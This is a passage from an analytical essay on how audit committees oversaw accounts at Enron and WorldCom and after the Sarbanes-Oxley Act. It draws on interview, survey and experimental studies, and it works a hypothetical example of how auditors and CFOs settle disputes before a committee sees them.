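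This answer seems right about the partnerships, because the board itself made the decision and lacked facts that any careful person would want first. The accounting is less clear-cut. Andersen gave the committee a mixed message by calling the accounting "high risk" while still approving the accounts, and most of the directors were not in a position to overrule Andersen on a technical point. They could have hired another firm to review the accounting, as one governance expert suggested at the Senate hearing, but that suggestion came five months after the bankruptcy.

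### WorldCom: an hour at a time

WorldCom's fraud was bigger and simpler than Enron's. Between 1999 and 2002, its finance staff made more than $9 billion of false or unsupported accounting entries. The most notorious involved line costs, the fees WorldCom paid other companies to carry its calls. These are running expenses and should reduce profit immediately. But on the orders of CFO Scott Sullivan, staff recorded $3.852 billion of them as assets in 2001 and early 2002, as if the company had bought equipment. This raised current profit by pushing the costs into later years.

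WorldCom's four-member audit committee was less qualified than Enron's. Max Bobbitt, the chairman, and James Allen had been executives at companies that WorldCom acquired. Francesco Galesi had owned a quarter of another acquired company, and Judith Areen had been a director of MCI, WorldCom's largest acquisition. The members were experienced, but Beresford and colleagues found that they did not understand the company's internal finances well enough, and that effective oversight would have required at least some of them to have more expertise.

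WorldCom's audit committee also spent less time in meetings than Enron's. From 1999 to 2001, it met three to five times a year for about an hour each time. In February 2002, when Enron was in the news, it met for nearly two hours.

The committee's listed duties fall under five headings. It reviewed the annual accounts, reviewed internal audit's reports and management's replies, recommended the external auditor, discussed accounting and controls with both sets of auditors without management, and had a say in who ran internal audit. If each duty is one agenda item, the arithmetic goes as follows:

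- Three to five hours a year, divided by five items, gives each item 36 to 60 minutes a year, or 12 minutes in a one-hour meeting.
- WorldCom reported about $110 billion of revenue over the 13 quarters from early 1999 to early 2002, which is about $34 billion a year.
- Dividing $34 billion by the hours gives roughly $7 billion to $11 billion of revenue for each hour the committee met.
- The false line-cost entries ran at about $800 million a quarter. At the same rate, that sum corresponds to between four and seven minutes of meeting time.

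Members would not have spread their time evenly, and an audit committee is not supposed to check individual entries. Still, in 12 minutes a member can hear a short presentation and ask one or two questions, but can hardly ask for a document, read it and come back to the subject. Even the sixteen hours or so that the directors' association suggested in 2000 would have allowed only a little over three hours a year for each duty, at a company that had bought dozens of businesses and never properly combined their accounting systems.

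### Why so little reached them

Members received a packet several days before each meeting. It contained an agenda, the previous minutes, lists of internal audits, the main problems internal audit had found, and Andersen's audit plans. Much of this evidently came from the internal auditors and Andersen, whereas at Runic the finance director controlled the agenda. WorldCom's arrangement looks healthier, but Sullivan and his staff had a great deal of control over what both sets of auditors could see.

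Internal audit, under its vice president Cynthia Cooper, reported to Sullivan in most respects. In 1999, when she asked for a revenue report for one of her projects, Sullivan told a colleague, "Do not give her the total picture". Until early 2002 her department mainly did operational audits, which examined questions such as whether a division was spending money efficiently, and left the financial statements to Andersen. One employee told the investigators that the department also wanted to avoid digging in Sullivan's "backyard".

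WorldCom's internal audit department was also small. The company had 3,111 employees and $1.3 billion of revenue for every internal auditor, compared with 1,639 employees and $408 million at other telecommunications companies. The audit committee reviewed the planned audits each year but did little to set priorities or follow up on the problems found.

These limits had a direct effect in 2001, when internal audit reviewed capital expenditure, or spending on lasting assets. Sullivan's staff were hiding the line costs there. A draft chart included $2.3 billion of spending by corporate headquarters. After some emails about what that spending consisted of, the auditors cut the figure to $174 million and added a footnote listing "line costs" among the items left out. Line costs were an ordinary running expense and had no obvious place in a chart of capital spending. But the audit was about spending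 in the field, the chart was only background, and nobody followed up on the footnote.

WorldCom's managers repeatedly refused to give Andersen access to the computerised general ledger, the master record of accounting entries, and Andersen did not tell the committee. It also did not tell the committee that it rated WorldCom a "maximum risk" client, as it had Enron. Its 2001 report rated the company's processes green, yellow or red, and every rating was green. Members took this to mean that the controls were excellent.

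The concealment defence is therefore much stronger for WorldCom than for Enron. Beresford and colleagues found no evidence that the outside directors knew of the fraud, and nothing in the directors' papers that should have made a reasonable member suspect it. The information was "both false and plausible". Oddly, line costs stayed at 42% of revenue quarter after quarter in an unsettled market, but Andersen apparently found this reassuring.

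The investigators still criticised WorldCom's audit committee, though not for failing to ask more when it knew enough to do so, as the Senate had criticised Enron's directors. They concluded that the committee was likely to learn of only the most blatant fraud because it met so little, had hardly any contact with staff below the top executives, and accepted an internal audit department that reported to the CFO. Nextgov's *WorldCom ills blamed on weak controls* (2004) reported that Richard Thornburgh, the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, blamed both the audit committee and internal audit.

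### June 2002

Internal audit uncovered the fraud after it stopped waiting for permission. In late May 2002 Cooper brought forward a follow-up to the 2001 review and widened it to cover some of the accounting. On 29 May a finance employee explained a gap in the figures as "prepaid capacity", a term Cooper's team had apparently never heard. David Myers, the controller, tried to talk Cooper out of continuing, and Sullivan asked her to wait until the third quarter, but she carried on. Gene Morse, one of her managers, found the first false entry soon after he gained access to the computerised journals. He said the entries were easy to find because they were so large and in round numbers. Andersen had been asking for access to the ledger that held them.

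Early in the audit, Cooper took the matter to Bobbitt and to Farrell Malone of KPMG, which had just replaced Andersen. She also told Bobbitt that Sullivan was resisting. Both men encouraged her to continue, but they wanted more information before involving the whole audit committee. On 17 June Myers admitted to Cooper that he had no support for the entries.

On the morning of 20 June, Sullivan asked Bobbitt to hold off telling the committee for the rest of the week, and Bobbitt refused. The committee met that day at KPMG's offices in Washington. Sullivan argued that the costs would bring in revenue later, so WorldCom could record them later. Malone said this was wrong. Some of the non-accountants found Sullivan's case reasonable, and some thought KPMG did not understand the industry well enough. The committee gave Sullivan until Monday, 24 June, to put his argument in writing.

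At Monday's meeting, KPMG rejected Sullivan's theory, and Andersen, by telephone, withdrew its approval of the 2001 accounts. WorldCom's general counsel asked for Sullivan's resignation, and the board fired him when he refused. The company announced the false entries on 25 June, five days after the committee first met about them.

The four members of WorldCom's audit committee noticed nothing for three years, then acted within a week. The main change was that a subordinate of the CFO had brought evidence directly to the committee's chairman. At Enron, Watkins's warning went to Lay instead, and lawyers summarised it and removed the alarming part before it reached the audit committee. The two episodes are good evidence that the route a warning takes can matter as much as the diligence of the people who hear it.

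Cooper's evidence might have had less effect a year earlier. Bernard Ebbers, the chief executive who had dominated WorldCom's board, had resigned in April, and Enron's collapse had made audit committees more nervous. KPMG had no earlier opinions on these accounts to defend, and Sullivan might well have persuaded the non-accountants if Malone had not been in the room. The committee's only contribution to that evidence was Bobbitt's support once Cooper had started investigating.

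### What two failures can show

The collapses of Enron and WorldCom can't show how often qualified committees with little time miss a fraud, or whether longer meetings would have caught these two frauds. Enron's committee met for about the normal length of time, so equally short meetings probably did no harm at many other companies. The two cases also aren't fully independent, because they happened at the same time and involved the same auditor.

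The Subcommittee picked more than a dozen red flags from three years of events at Enron with the benefit of hindsight. Beresford and colleagues were more careful in judging WorldCom's board. They thought directors who knew the business better might have noticed that reported capital spending was falling more slowly than actual spending, but they called this "quite speculative" because some operating staff had seen the gap without suspecting wrongdoing. They also said they could not know whether an active board would have caught the fraud sooner.

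Even so, the single case of Enron is enough to refute the idea that expert members guarantee close oversight, since its committee included an accounting professor and a chartered accountant. Some of what the committees did can also be judged without knowing how things ended. Twelve deals with the CFO's own partnerships deserved more than half an hour and a two-page list even if every price had been fair, and the approval sheets would have been just as incomplete if Enron had survived.

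## What American committee members said after the 2002 reform

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law on 30 July 2002, five weeks after WorldCom announced its false entries. It gave audit committees the powers in Section 301, and it required chief executives and CFOs to certify the accounts personally and managers to report on whether their internal controls worked. Companies also had to disclose whether their audit committee included a financial expert. Over the next decade, several groups of researchers asked American committee members how they worked under the new rules.

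Beasley, Carcello and colleagues interviewed 42 audit committee members at US public companies for *The Audit Committee Oversight Process*. They looked at six parts of the job: accepting a seat, choosing new members, running meetings, overseeing financial reporting, overseeing the internal and external auditors, and other activities. Many members tried to monitor financial reporting effectively and wanted to avoid serving on ceremonial committees, but the researchers found both substantive monitoring and ceremonial action in each area.

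This mixture rules out a simple split in which committees oversee the accounts substantively and everything else ceremonially. It doesn't show how common each kind of behaviour is. Even if the 42 had been a random sample, when half of them gave an answer, the share of all members who would give it could be anywhere from about 35% to 65%.

The choice of areas may also have affected what the researchers heard. According to Brennan and Kirwan, the study took its standard of good practice from a framework by the Audit Committee Institute of the accounting firm KPMG. Such a framework is a sensible guide to a committee's formal duties, but Turley and Zaman's British case study had found that the most significant effects came outside formal meetings and procedures.

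### Six parts of the job

Other interviews and surveys describe how directors come to join a committee. A careful candidate can read the company's filings, talk to the external auditor and ask why the last member left, while a less careful one accepts because a friend on the board suggested it. Sitting members can ask similar questions each year before agreeing to stay. The wish to avoid ceremonial committees probably has the most effect before a director joins, when the candidate can easily refuse.

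However, if careful directors act on that wish and turn down companies whose committees look weak, those companies will fill their seats with people who asked fewer questions. The careful directors would gather at the companies that needed them least. Careful directors may also be the most willing to talk to researchers.

Companies' choice of members depends partly on what counts as expertise. *Audit Committee Members' Social Identities and Corporate Governance Roles* (Obermire, 2016) describes the argument over this after the Act. The SEC first proposed that a financial expert should have experience preparing or auditing accounts. Many people objected that small companies would struggle to find such directors, and that committee members oversee accounts rather than prepare them. The final definition also accepts experience analysing or evaluating accounts, or actively supervising people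 who do any of this work. A former chief executive who supervised a CFO can therefore qualify without having prepared accounts.

Some directors still thought that the Act put too much weight on financial expertise. Cohen, Hayes and colleagues (2013), in *The effectiveness of SOX regulation*, interviewed 22 experienced directors of American companies. Some worried that companies were passing over people who knew the law or the financial markets, and that the quality of disclosures could suffer because accounting judgements also need business sense. The concern is reasonable, though WorldCom's committee had plenty of business experience and too little accounting expertise. Expertise is also little evidence of independence when the chief executive helps to pick the directors.

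Members seem to have spent too much of their meetings listening. KPMG surveyed about 280 American committee members between November 2008 and February 2009. According to a summary by North Carolina State University's ERM Initiative, 46% said that meetings would improve with more discussion and questions and fewer presentations. Another 42% wanted the committee to prioritise its agenda items better. When KPMG asked what would make the committee itself more effective, 30% chose better agendas and 18% chose a better flow of information.

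These complaints are fairly strong evidence because the members were criticising meetings they had the authority to change. A presentation fills the time with material that management or the auditors selected, and it can leave everyone feeling well informed. The figures don't show how many meetings had this problem, since a member of a good committee can also want more discussion.

Members reported the clearest improvement in their oversight of financial reporting. Directors in Cohen and colleagues' study thought the Act had strengthened the committee's monitoring, and they credited its requirements on financial expertise and internal controls. They said that members had become more diligent in substance. They also thought that certification by the chief executive had made people throughout the reporting process take more responsibility for their part of the accounts, although it added considerable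 cost.

The same directors also described a more ceremonial change. They said committees and external auditors had begun to decide accounting policy, such as when to count a sale as revenue, in a formalistic way that would protect them against lawsuits. A committee that wants this protection has reason to choose the accounting treatment it can most easily defend and to keep a full record of how it chose. This may lead to better accounts, since a treatment that nobody can defend is often wrong. But the treatment that is safest in court doesn't always describe the business best, and a committee can keep a full record without ever seriously considering an alternative.

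Members' accounts of how they oversee auditors are mixed too. The directors in Cohen and colleagues' study said the scope, responsibility and status of internal auditors had improved substantially. Higher status could make a practical difference, because the CFO at WorldCom had been able to keep internal audit away from the financial statements.

The Act also gave the committee responsibility for choosing the external auditor, but members told Almer, Philbrick and Rupley (*What Drives Auditor Selection?*, 2014) that management still had input. They relied on managers, who are in a good position to know, to tell them whether an audit partner had a reputation for being accessible and prompt. Auditors still saw management as having significant influence over their hiring and pay, according to research that Pevzner, Abernathy and colleagues cited in a 2015 letter to the SEC.

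Tremblay and Gendron interviewed ten Canadian committee members and found a good deal of superficial compliance with the new rules, but Brennan and Kirwan point out one exception. The members had stopped treating lower audit fees as a priority because they increasingly connected the fee with the quality of the work. This is a small but useful sign of real change, because no longer pushing for lower fees costs the company money, while symbolic compliance usually costs little.

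Committees have also taken on duties beyond the accounts and the auditors, and good work on these is harder to define. One is enterprise risk management, the attempt to look at all of a company's risks together. Brennan and Kirwan summarise interviews with audit partners, CFOs and committee members at 11 American companies, who disagreed about what it involved. A committee can hardly test whether management is doing it well if the people involved define it differently.

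Only 21% of the members in KPMG's 2008–2009 survey said that their committee evaluated members individually. Evaluators who assess only the committee as a whole can judge it effective even if one member never reads the papers.

### Why neither theory fits

In every area, Beasley and colleagues found some behaviour that fits agency theory and some that fits institutional theory, and so concluded that neither theory fully explained their results.

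The conclusion is right, but the standard it applies to both theories is high. The theories also answer partly different questions. Institutional theory mainly explains why companies set up committees and why the committees look alike, while agency theory is about what owners want from the members. A company can set up a committee for show and then appoint someone who takes the work seriously, as Scrimshaw's new director did when he asked what the acronyms meant. Owners can also want close monitoring when the members have too little time for it.

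A mixed result can also arise in several ways. Some members may be diligent and others not. The same member may question an estimate closely but approve a long policy document without reading it. Or a single act may be both substantive and ceremonial, as when a member asks a question partly to learn the answer and partly so that the minutes show someone asked. Interviews can separate the first two fairly well. The third is much harder to identify, because members may not know which motive came first.

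*Contemporary Accounting Research* published the study and, in the same issue, a response by the Canadian researcher Yves Gendron. In *Discussion of "The Audit Committee Oversight Process": Advocating Openness in Accounting Research*, Gendron (2009) argued that researchers should use qualitative methods to understand how governance works in practice, and draw on a wider range of theories. He called this variety "multivocality".

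Gendron's case for openness is directly relevant to the mixed result, because a researcher who brings two theories to an interview is likely to sort the answers into two categories and place a member who does something else partly in each. Obermire describes two other possibilities. In resource dependence theory, the committee is management's partner and helps the company get what it needs, such as money or contacts. For example, a former banker who helps the CFO prepare for a bond issue is providing real help but isn't monitoring anyone. In managerial hegemony theory, management controls the committee, which exists only because the rules require one.

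Adding theories also carries a risk, because with four available, almost any answer will fit one of them, and a researcher can explain everything after the fact without predicting anything. The extra theories are most useful when they predict which members will behave in which way.

### Accountants and later appointees

Many of the answers Beasley and colleagues heard varied with the person and the company. The most notable differences were between members with and without accounting expertise, and between those who joined their committee before the Act and those who joined after.

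The researchers spoke to everyone after the reform, so the second difference is between two groups of people at one time and doesn't measure what the Act did. Members who joined before 2002 had been at the company longer and may have been closer to its managers, while those who joined later had accepted the job knowing about Enron, WorldCom and the new rules. Some people who would have been happy with the old kind of committee had presumably left or declined to join.

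The two differences probably also overlap. Companies had a new reason to recruit financial experts after 2002, so later appointees were more likely to have accounting expertise. Separating the effects would mean dividing the 42 members into four groups averaging between ten and eleven people, which is enough to suggest an explanation but too few to test it.

Expertise may matter because, as Obermire argues, people take beliefs and habits from their professions as well as skills. Former auditors are used to checking what managers say, so she expected them to see themselves as monitors. Former chief executives have faced the same problems as managers and may see their job as helping them. She expected venture capitalists to do some of both, since they advise young companies and also scrutinize their accounts.

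Obermire interviewed 26 committee members and found four such professional identities. These identities appeared to influence how members saw their role, how strongly they identified with the company and its managers, and their judgements. She then looked at companies that had recently sold shares to the public for the first time. She checked whether each company later had to correct its published accounts, whether it had a serious weakness in its controls, and whether its profits met or just beat analysts' forecasts, which can be a sign that managers have nudged the figures.

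The results suggested that members' professional backgrounds were related to the quality of monitoring, and that some kinds of experience that normally count as financial expertise worked better than others. This raises doubts about the SEC's broad definition, which lets a company report that it has an expert whether that person spent a career auditing accounts or supervising those who prepared them. The pattern doesn't prove that the directors caused the difference, because new companies may choose directors to suit problems they already have.

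### The same case, before and after the Act

Interviews held after 2002 rely on memory for what happened earlier. The experiment reported in *Audit Committee Member Support for Proposed Audit Adjustments* avoids this problem because researchers collected answers from the original 131 participants before the Act and from 241 members after it.

The case concerned an audit adjustment, which is a change to the accounts proposed by the external auditor. If management resists, the adjustment becomes a contentious accounting issue, and the committee's support can decide whether it is made. Committee members after the Act were significantly more likely to support the auditor than those before it.

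The whole increase came from members who were certified public accountants (CPAs). The researchers also found that members after the Act generally felt more responsible for resolving the issue, thought committees had more expertise to judge it, and cared more about accurate and conservative reporting.

Before Enron and the collapse of Andersen, the CPAs may have trusted their own judgement and been comfortable leaving management some room. They may have shifted because they now expected to take most of the blame if the auditor turned out to be right, which would fit the fear of lawsuits that directors described to Cohen and colleagues. Or they may have come to take the auditor's argument more seriously. Either explanation would produce the same answer on the questionnaire, but only the second would clearly mean better oversight.

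If non-accountants shared the stronger sense of responsibility, it did not make them more likely to back the auditor. A survey of attitudes alone could then have suggested a broad improvement in oversight when only accountants' judgements had changed. Feeling responsible may not help much if a member can't tell whether the auditor or the CFO has the better argument.

Among members surveyed after the Act, those who supported the adjustment viewed the law more favourably and believed more strongly that committees had gained power. Members who think the committee has power may be more willing to use it. It is equally possible that members who had just sided with the auditor on paper then described the committee in a way that fit that choice.

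### How far the answers can be trusted

The NC State ERM Initiative's *The Audit Committee Journey* summarises a KPMG report in which 91% of audit committee members said their committee was more effective than before the Act. Much of the gain they reported was in the traditional work of overseeing financial reporting.

Such a high figure is weak evidence of how large the improvement was. Members had spent more hours on the work and taken on more legal risk, and few people would conclude that this had achieved nothing. Those who joined after 2002 also had no experience of the earlier committee to compare with.

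Self-reports are more informative when they differ between members. In *Audit Committee Oversight of Fraud Risk*, Wilbanks, Hermanson and Sharma surveyed 134 American committee members about what their committees did to address the risk of fraudulent accounts. Members with personal ties to the chief executive reported less action. If all members exaggerated their diligence to about the same degree, the general level would be too high but this difference would remain. The difference would be misleading only if members with such ties described their committees more modestly than other members did, which seems unlikely.

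The experiment has a similar problem. Committee members risk nothing by backing an auditor in an invented case, so they probably gave more support than they would in a real dispute. If they exaggerated equally in both rounds, the comparison of answers before and after the Act would still hold. But the exaggeration may have grown, because by the second round American directors knew that siding with the auditor was the respectable answer.

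The CPA result partly answers this objection, because it makes it less likely that the whole change was for show. Non-accountants had seen the same news coverage and knew what the respectable answer was, yet their support did not rise. A general wish to look good should have affected both groups, although accountants may have felt more pressure because the scandals had embarrassed their own profession.

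Better study design can reduce the problem further. In *The State of Audit Quality*, Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) asked participants to choose between imaginary auditors who differed in experience, inspection record, quality controls and other traits. Each choice meant giving up one advantage to get another, so no single answer would make a participant look conscientious. Interviews with committee members supported the results. This agreement is reassuring, although both methods rely on what people say when no real contract is at stake.

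Even if members' judgement really changed, the Act may not have been the cause. Reform had already begun in 1999, when a panel sponsored by the New York Stock Exchange and the National Association of Securities Dealers made ten recommendations for strengthening audit committees. Obermire recounts that regulators, the exchanges and the accounting profession adopted several of them before Enron failed. The scandals must also have frightened directors. The 241 members in the second round were different people from the original 131, so some of the change may have come from new members joining rather than existing members changing their minds. The cause matters to anyone who hopes to get the same effect by copying the law, though it may matter less to investors.

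The evidence is weakest on whether committee members would act on their judgements in practice. The experiment presents the member with a dispute and clearly states the auditor's proposal. Real disputes often end before they reach the committee, so a member who would firmly support the auditor in an experiment might never have the chance to do so. Brennan and Kirwan describe interviews at seven Malaysian companies, where auditors and managers negotiated frequently and took a dispute to the committee only if it was very material and they could not settle it. The committees then mostly acted as mediators and generally did not take sides.

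Section 301 makes the audit committee responsible for resolving disagreements between management and the auditor, but Cohen and colleagues found that committees' roles in accounting disputes varied because directors interpreted the law differently. One committee could think it must decide who is right, while another could think it enough to make sure the two sides agree, and so accept a compromise without asking whether the resulting figure is correct.

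The lists of uncorrected errors that auditors give to committees would be more direct evidence. If members had really become more demanding, those lists should have become shorter after 2002 at companies where auditors were finding as many errors as before, and the minutes should show the committee asking for some of the corrections. Outsiders rarely see the lists or the minutes.

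## What auditors saw in 2000, 2006 and the 2020s

An audit partner who has served a dozen companies can compare audit committees more broadly than someone who has sat on only one or two. Three American accounting professors, Jeffrey Cohen, Ganesh Krishnamoorthy and Arnold Wright, have asked auditors about these committees three times over roughly 25 years. They began before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, so auditors described the older committees at the time rather than from memory.

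Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright interviewed 36 auditors in 1999 and 2000 for *Corporate Governance and the Audit Process* (2002). In 2006 they interviewed 30 managers and partners from three of the Big Four, the accounting firms that audit most large companies, for *Corporate Governance in the Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Era* (2010). For the latest study, they and Peytcheva interviewed 21 Big Four partners with an average of 26.8 years' experience. The American Accounting Association summarises the findings in *Corporate Governance and the Audit Process Revisited*. These interviews probably date from the early 2020s, because the partners discussed a disclosure rule that took effect in 2019 and Cohen's *Vita* (2024) listed the study as under revision in November 2024.

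| | 1999–2000 | 2006 | 2020s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings between auditor and committee | Two or three a year | More than six a year on average | More informal contact with the chair between meetings |
| Members' expertise | Often too little for the job | Substantially greater | Greater still, but often limited on cybersecurity |
| Questioning | Basic | Aggressive | More dialogue, especially about what the auditor will publish |
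| Most influence over hiring and firing the auditor | Management, which auditors saw as the main driver of governance generally | Management | Often the chief executive or CFO |
| Who resolves contentious accounting issues | Auditor and management, with little help from the committee | Auditor and management, often before the committee hears of the issue | Auditor and management, typically before the issue reaches the committee |

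### What improved and what did not

In 2000, auditors met committees regularly, took them through the audit plan and told them about significant disagreements with management. But according to Brennan and Kirwan's summary, the members' questions were too basic to help resolve a contentious issue. Auditors saw the meeting more as a "reporting action" than a conversation, and several said committees were typically ineffective and lacked power.

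The auditors also named management as the main driver of corporate governance. This is odd under agency theory, because governance is supposed to restrain management, but it may have been accurate at the time. Andersen was giving Enron's committee its "high risk" ratings in the same two years, and no member objected.

By 2006 auditors said committee members, whom they had earlier described as passive, had become much more active, diligent, knowledgeable and powerful. Committees also met more often, partly because the Act gave them more work, so six meetings a year don't necessarily allow more time for each item than three did. The change from basic to aggressive questioning is better evidence of substantive oversight, because extra duties alone would not have produced it.

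The partners interviewed in the 2020s thought committees were more diligent, independent and technically capable than in earlier periods. They also described two newer developments whose benefits are less clear. One concerns critical audit matters, the especially difficult judgements that auditors of most larger listed companies must now describe in their public reports. The requirement has led to more discussion between auditors and committees, but some committees press the auditor to limit the wording to protect sensitive information. These committees are using their influence over the auditor to reduce what shareholders learn, although a company can have good reasons to keep a detail private.

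Cybersecurity now also takes up much of audit committees' attention. Members often know little about it and rely on the auditor to educate them. A committee in this position will struggle to judge whether the auditor has done enough work on the subject.

Control over auditor appointments and the resolution of disputes hardly changed. Despite Section 301, auditors in 2006 still described management as the driving force in appointments, and some said that chief executives had become more involved since the Act. The partners in the 2020s drew the same distinction between formal authority and "actual influence". About half of the auditors in 2006 said that discussions with the committee did not help to resolve disputes.

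Committees improved most at the things they could do by themselves, such as meeting more often, reading more closely and recruiting an accountant. Taking over appointments and disputes would have required executives and auditors to give up a working arrangement that suited both. Cohen has explained that part of the arrangement's appeal is that auditors need a lot of information from management, and settling problems with management directly helps maintain a good relationship.

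The auditors' criticisms deserve more weight than their praise. Committees are formally the auditor's client and can renew its contract, so a partner has a reason to call them diligent. But audit firms depend on being seen as independent, so a partner gains nothing by telling researchers that the executives whose figures the firm checks have the most say in whether it keeps the work.

The comparison over time is rougher because the three groups were small and their membership differed. The 2006 group included managers as well as partners, while the latest group consisted only of partners, who have reached the top of their firms by getting on with clients. These differences are too small to explain a shift from "basic" to "aggressive" questioning. It is harder to tell whether committees improved further after 2006, because the partners were comparing the present with their own memories.

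### How a dispute becomes an agreed figure

An issue can already be settled when it reaches the audit committee. For example, a hypothetical company that makes pumps with a two-year guarantee must include an estimate of future repair costs in its accounts.

1. In the autumn, the auditor's staff notice that repair claims are rising. Management's draft sets aside $20 million, and the auditors calculate $32 million. They raise the difference with the controller's staff.
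2. The controller replies that a faulty seal caused many of the claims and that the factory has replaced it. The auditors check the repair records and accept part of this explanation.
3. The audit partner and the CFO discuss what remains. The partner consults specialists at the audit firm, the CFO consults the chief executive, and they agree on $26 million.
4. One of them telephones the committee's chair, who dislikes surprises. The chair decides that the matter is in hand and gives it ten minutes on the agenda.
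5. Management's paper explains how the company arrived at $26 million. The auditor's report lists repair costs among the year's significant estimates and calls the figure reasonable.
6. At the meeting, a member asks whether the auditor is comfortable with the estimate. The partner says yes, and the committee moves on.

Nobody has lied, but committee members see one figure that both sides support, although the two sides were $12 million apart six weeks earlier. To test the estimate properly, members would need to ask where each side started and why it changed its position, and nothing in the papers would prompt them to ask.

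A former auditor's account, published by the law firm Perkins Coie, describes the early steps similarly. Disagreements stayed with management for days or weeks while both sides did more work and looked for a solution. Only a significant disagreement that was still unresolved at the end of the audit would go to the committee, and the writer never saw this happen in four years. An auditor with four years' experience is fairly junior and may not hear everything a partner tells the committee, so the account is better evidence of the routine than of how often disagreements reach the committee.

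American auditing standards partly address this problem by requiring the auditor to report significant disagreements even after the two sides have settled them. But a difference of opinion does not count as a disagreement if it rested on incomplete facts or preliminary information and the auditor resolved it after learning more. The exclusion is sensible, since committees would otherwise hear about every misunderstanding. In the pump case, though, the auditor can honestly say that the $32 million was preliminary and that the news about the seal resolved the matter. If the seal justified only a $2 million reduction and the partner conceded the other $4 million to finish the audit on time, the committee would probably hear the same explanation.

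### A third of British discussions

American auditors described pre-settlement as typical but did not quantify it. Beattie, Fearnley and Hines measured something close to it in *Boundary Spanning and Gatekeeping Roles of UK Audit Committees*. In 2007 they surveyed 498 people connected with British listed companies: 130 audit committee chairs, 149 CFOs and 219 audit partners. Each respondent marked which of 32 financial reporting issues had been discussed in the latest year and who had taken part.

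The respondents reported 5,445 discussions. The CFO, the audit partner, the chair and the full committee all took part in 37% of them. The chair took part without the rest of the committee in another 6%. Neither the chair nor the committee took part in 35%. This included 28% in which the CFO and the audit partner dealt with the matter together, and about 7% that involved only one of the two, presumably with other managers, audit staff or lawyers.

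Beattie and colleagues found that committees were more involved in matters concerning the audit itself, such as its planning, than in those concerning the accounts. Neither the committee nor its chair took part in 25% of discussions about the audit, and the chair acted alone in 11%. The researchers suggest that the British governance code may explain the difference, because it lists the committee's duties towards the audit in detail but describes its duties towards the accounts more generally.

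The 35% includes routine exchanges as well as disputes that executives and auditors settled in private. The survey defined a discussion as any matter that a participant raised and others considered in speech or writing, so a CFO asking the auditor how a new rule works would count. Committees and their chairs were absent from 62% of discussions about dividends from subsidiaries, which are rarely controversial, but from only 17% of those about fraud and illegal acts. They were also usually included in discussions about whether the company could stay in business. This pattern looks more like sensible rationing of a committee's time than evasion, although 17% is still a lot of discussions about fraud to miss.

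The answers also depended heavily on whom the researchers asked. Chairs said that they and their committees had missed 21% of discussions, while audit partners put the figure at 38% and CFOs at 45%. All three groups reported about the same number of issues, with medians of 10 or 11, so the chairs' lower figure was not simply a result of their not hearing about some discussions. They apparently remembered the same kinds of discussion but gave themselves a larger part in them. Some of the gap may exist because the chairs, CFOs and partners did not all come from the same companies. Even so, the gap is large enough to call for caution about studies that ask only committee members how involved they are.

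In earlier case studies at nine British companies, Beattie and colleagues found that the chair was usually the member who knew most about accounting. The chair followed issues as they developed and decided which of them the committee would see, a role the researchers call gatekeeping. CFOs and audit partners wanted to agree on a position before taking it to the chair or the committee, and the committee often only reviewed or approved it at the end. A chair can therefore provide substantive oversight while the committee as a whole remains fairly ceremonial. This is efficient if the chair is good, but the other members have no way of noticing if the chair does the job poorly.

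None of the 47 issues in the case studies ended with accounts that broke the rules. This is only partly reassuring, because accounting rules often allow a range of answers. In the pump case, both $22 million and $30 million might comply.

### Mediation in Malaysia

Some disputes do reach the committee, and how it handles them affects how people settle the rest. Salleh and Stewart (2012), in *The role of the audit committee in resolving auditor-client disagreements*, studied seven listed companies in Malaysia. At each company they interviewed a committee member, the CFO or finance manager, and the external auditor. This let them compare three accounts from the same company, which was not possible with the British survey.

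Committees mediated when an issue was very material, meaning large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. They gathered information, gave advice and suggested solutions. They also used their control of the agenda to decide when the two sides would discuss the problem, whereas at Runic the finance director had controlled the agenda. With two exceptions, the interviewees said the committee did not take sides, and the result was generally a compromise.

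Salleh and Stewart see this as active involvement that goes beyond oversight, and it is more than approving an agreed paper. Whether it produces better accounts depends on the dispute. If two people honestly disagree about an estimate of repair costs, a figure in between is often a good answer. But if the rules require a company to record a cost this year and the CFO wants to record it next year, putting half in each year is wrong. A mediator who usually seeks a compromise also gives both sides a reason to start with extreme figures.

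Salleh and Stewart (2013) followed this up in *Audit committee involvement in resolving contentious accounting issues* with a survey of Malaysian CFOs, committee chairs and auditors, which drew 98 usable responses. Contentious issues came up regularly, mainly because they involved judgement. The respondents agreed that committees helped to resolve them by listening, asking questions and making recommendations. American auditors in 2006 had been much less positive. As in Britain, the chairs saw more committee involvement than the CFOs and auditors did.

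### Bypassed, or feared?

All this evidence is consistent with two explanations for why a committee seldom faces a dispute. The CFO and the auditor may bypass it, or, as the Canadian members told Gendron and Bédard, its power may make them settle beforehand.

The pump case shows how the Canadian reading could work. Suppose that the CFO and the audit partner both expect the committee to choose one side's figure, and to choose the auditor's $32 million four times in five. On average, taking the dispute to the committee would produce:

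0.8 × $32 million + 0.2 × $20 million = $29.6 million

The CFO has little reason to hold out for much less than $29.6 million, and the partner little reason to insist on much more, so they settle near that figure. If they expect the committee to back management four times in five, the same calculation gives $22.4 million. If they expect it to split the difference, as the Malaysian committees tended to, they settle at $26 million. In all three cases the committee receives an agreed figure and no dispute, so the minutes would look identical even though the accounts would differ by as much as $7.2 million.

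An auditor's fear of angering the CFO can also cancel out most of the effect of a strong committee. Suppose the partner expects that going to the committee would anger the CFO, and would concede $3 million of the disputed amount to avoid that. The partner would now accept $26.6 million, even with a committee that backs the auditor four times in five.

The Canadian reading therefore holds only if the committee is likely to support the better argument, the auditor is willing to take disputes to it, and the committee sometimes questions what the auditor and management have already agreed. Otherwise, the easiest way for them to deal with a powerful committee is to agree on something before it meets.

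The evidence on the first point is fairly encouraging for the United States. In the experiment in *Audit Committee Member Support for Proposed Audit Adjustments*, accountants were more willing to back the auditor after the Act, so a CFO facing a committee that includes an accountant has some reason to concede early.

The second point is the weak one, because auditors in both 2006 and the 2020s said that management had more influence than the committee over whether they kept their jobs. That gives the auditor, who would have to carry out the threat, a reason not to. J. Michael Cook, a former head of Deloitte who chaired the audit committees of Eli Lilly and Comcast, described managers at other companies who assured the committee that it was in charge and then told the auditor, "You work for us". Cook wanted the committee to be a court of last resort, but doubted that many committees could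 decide a hard accounting question independently.

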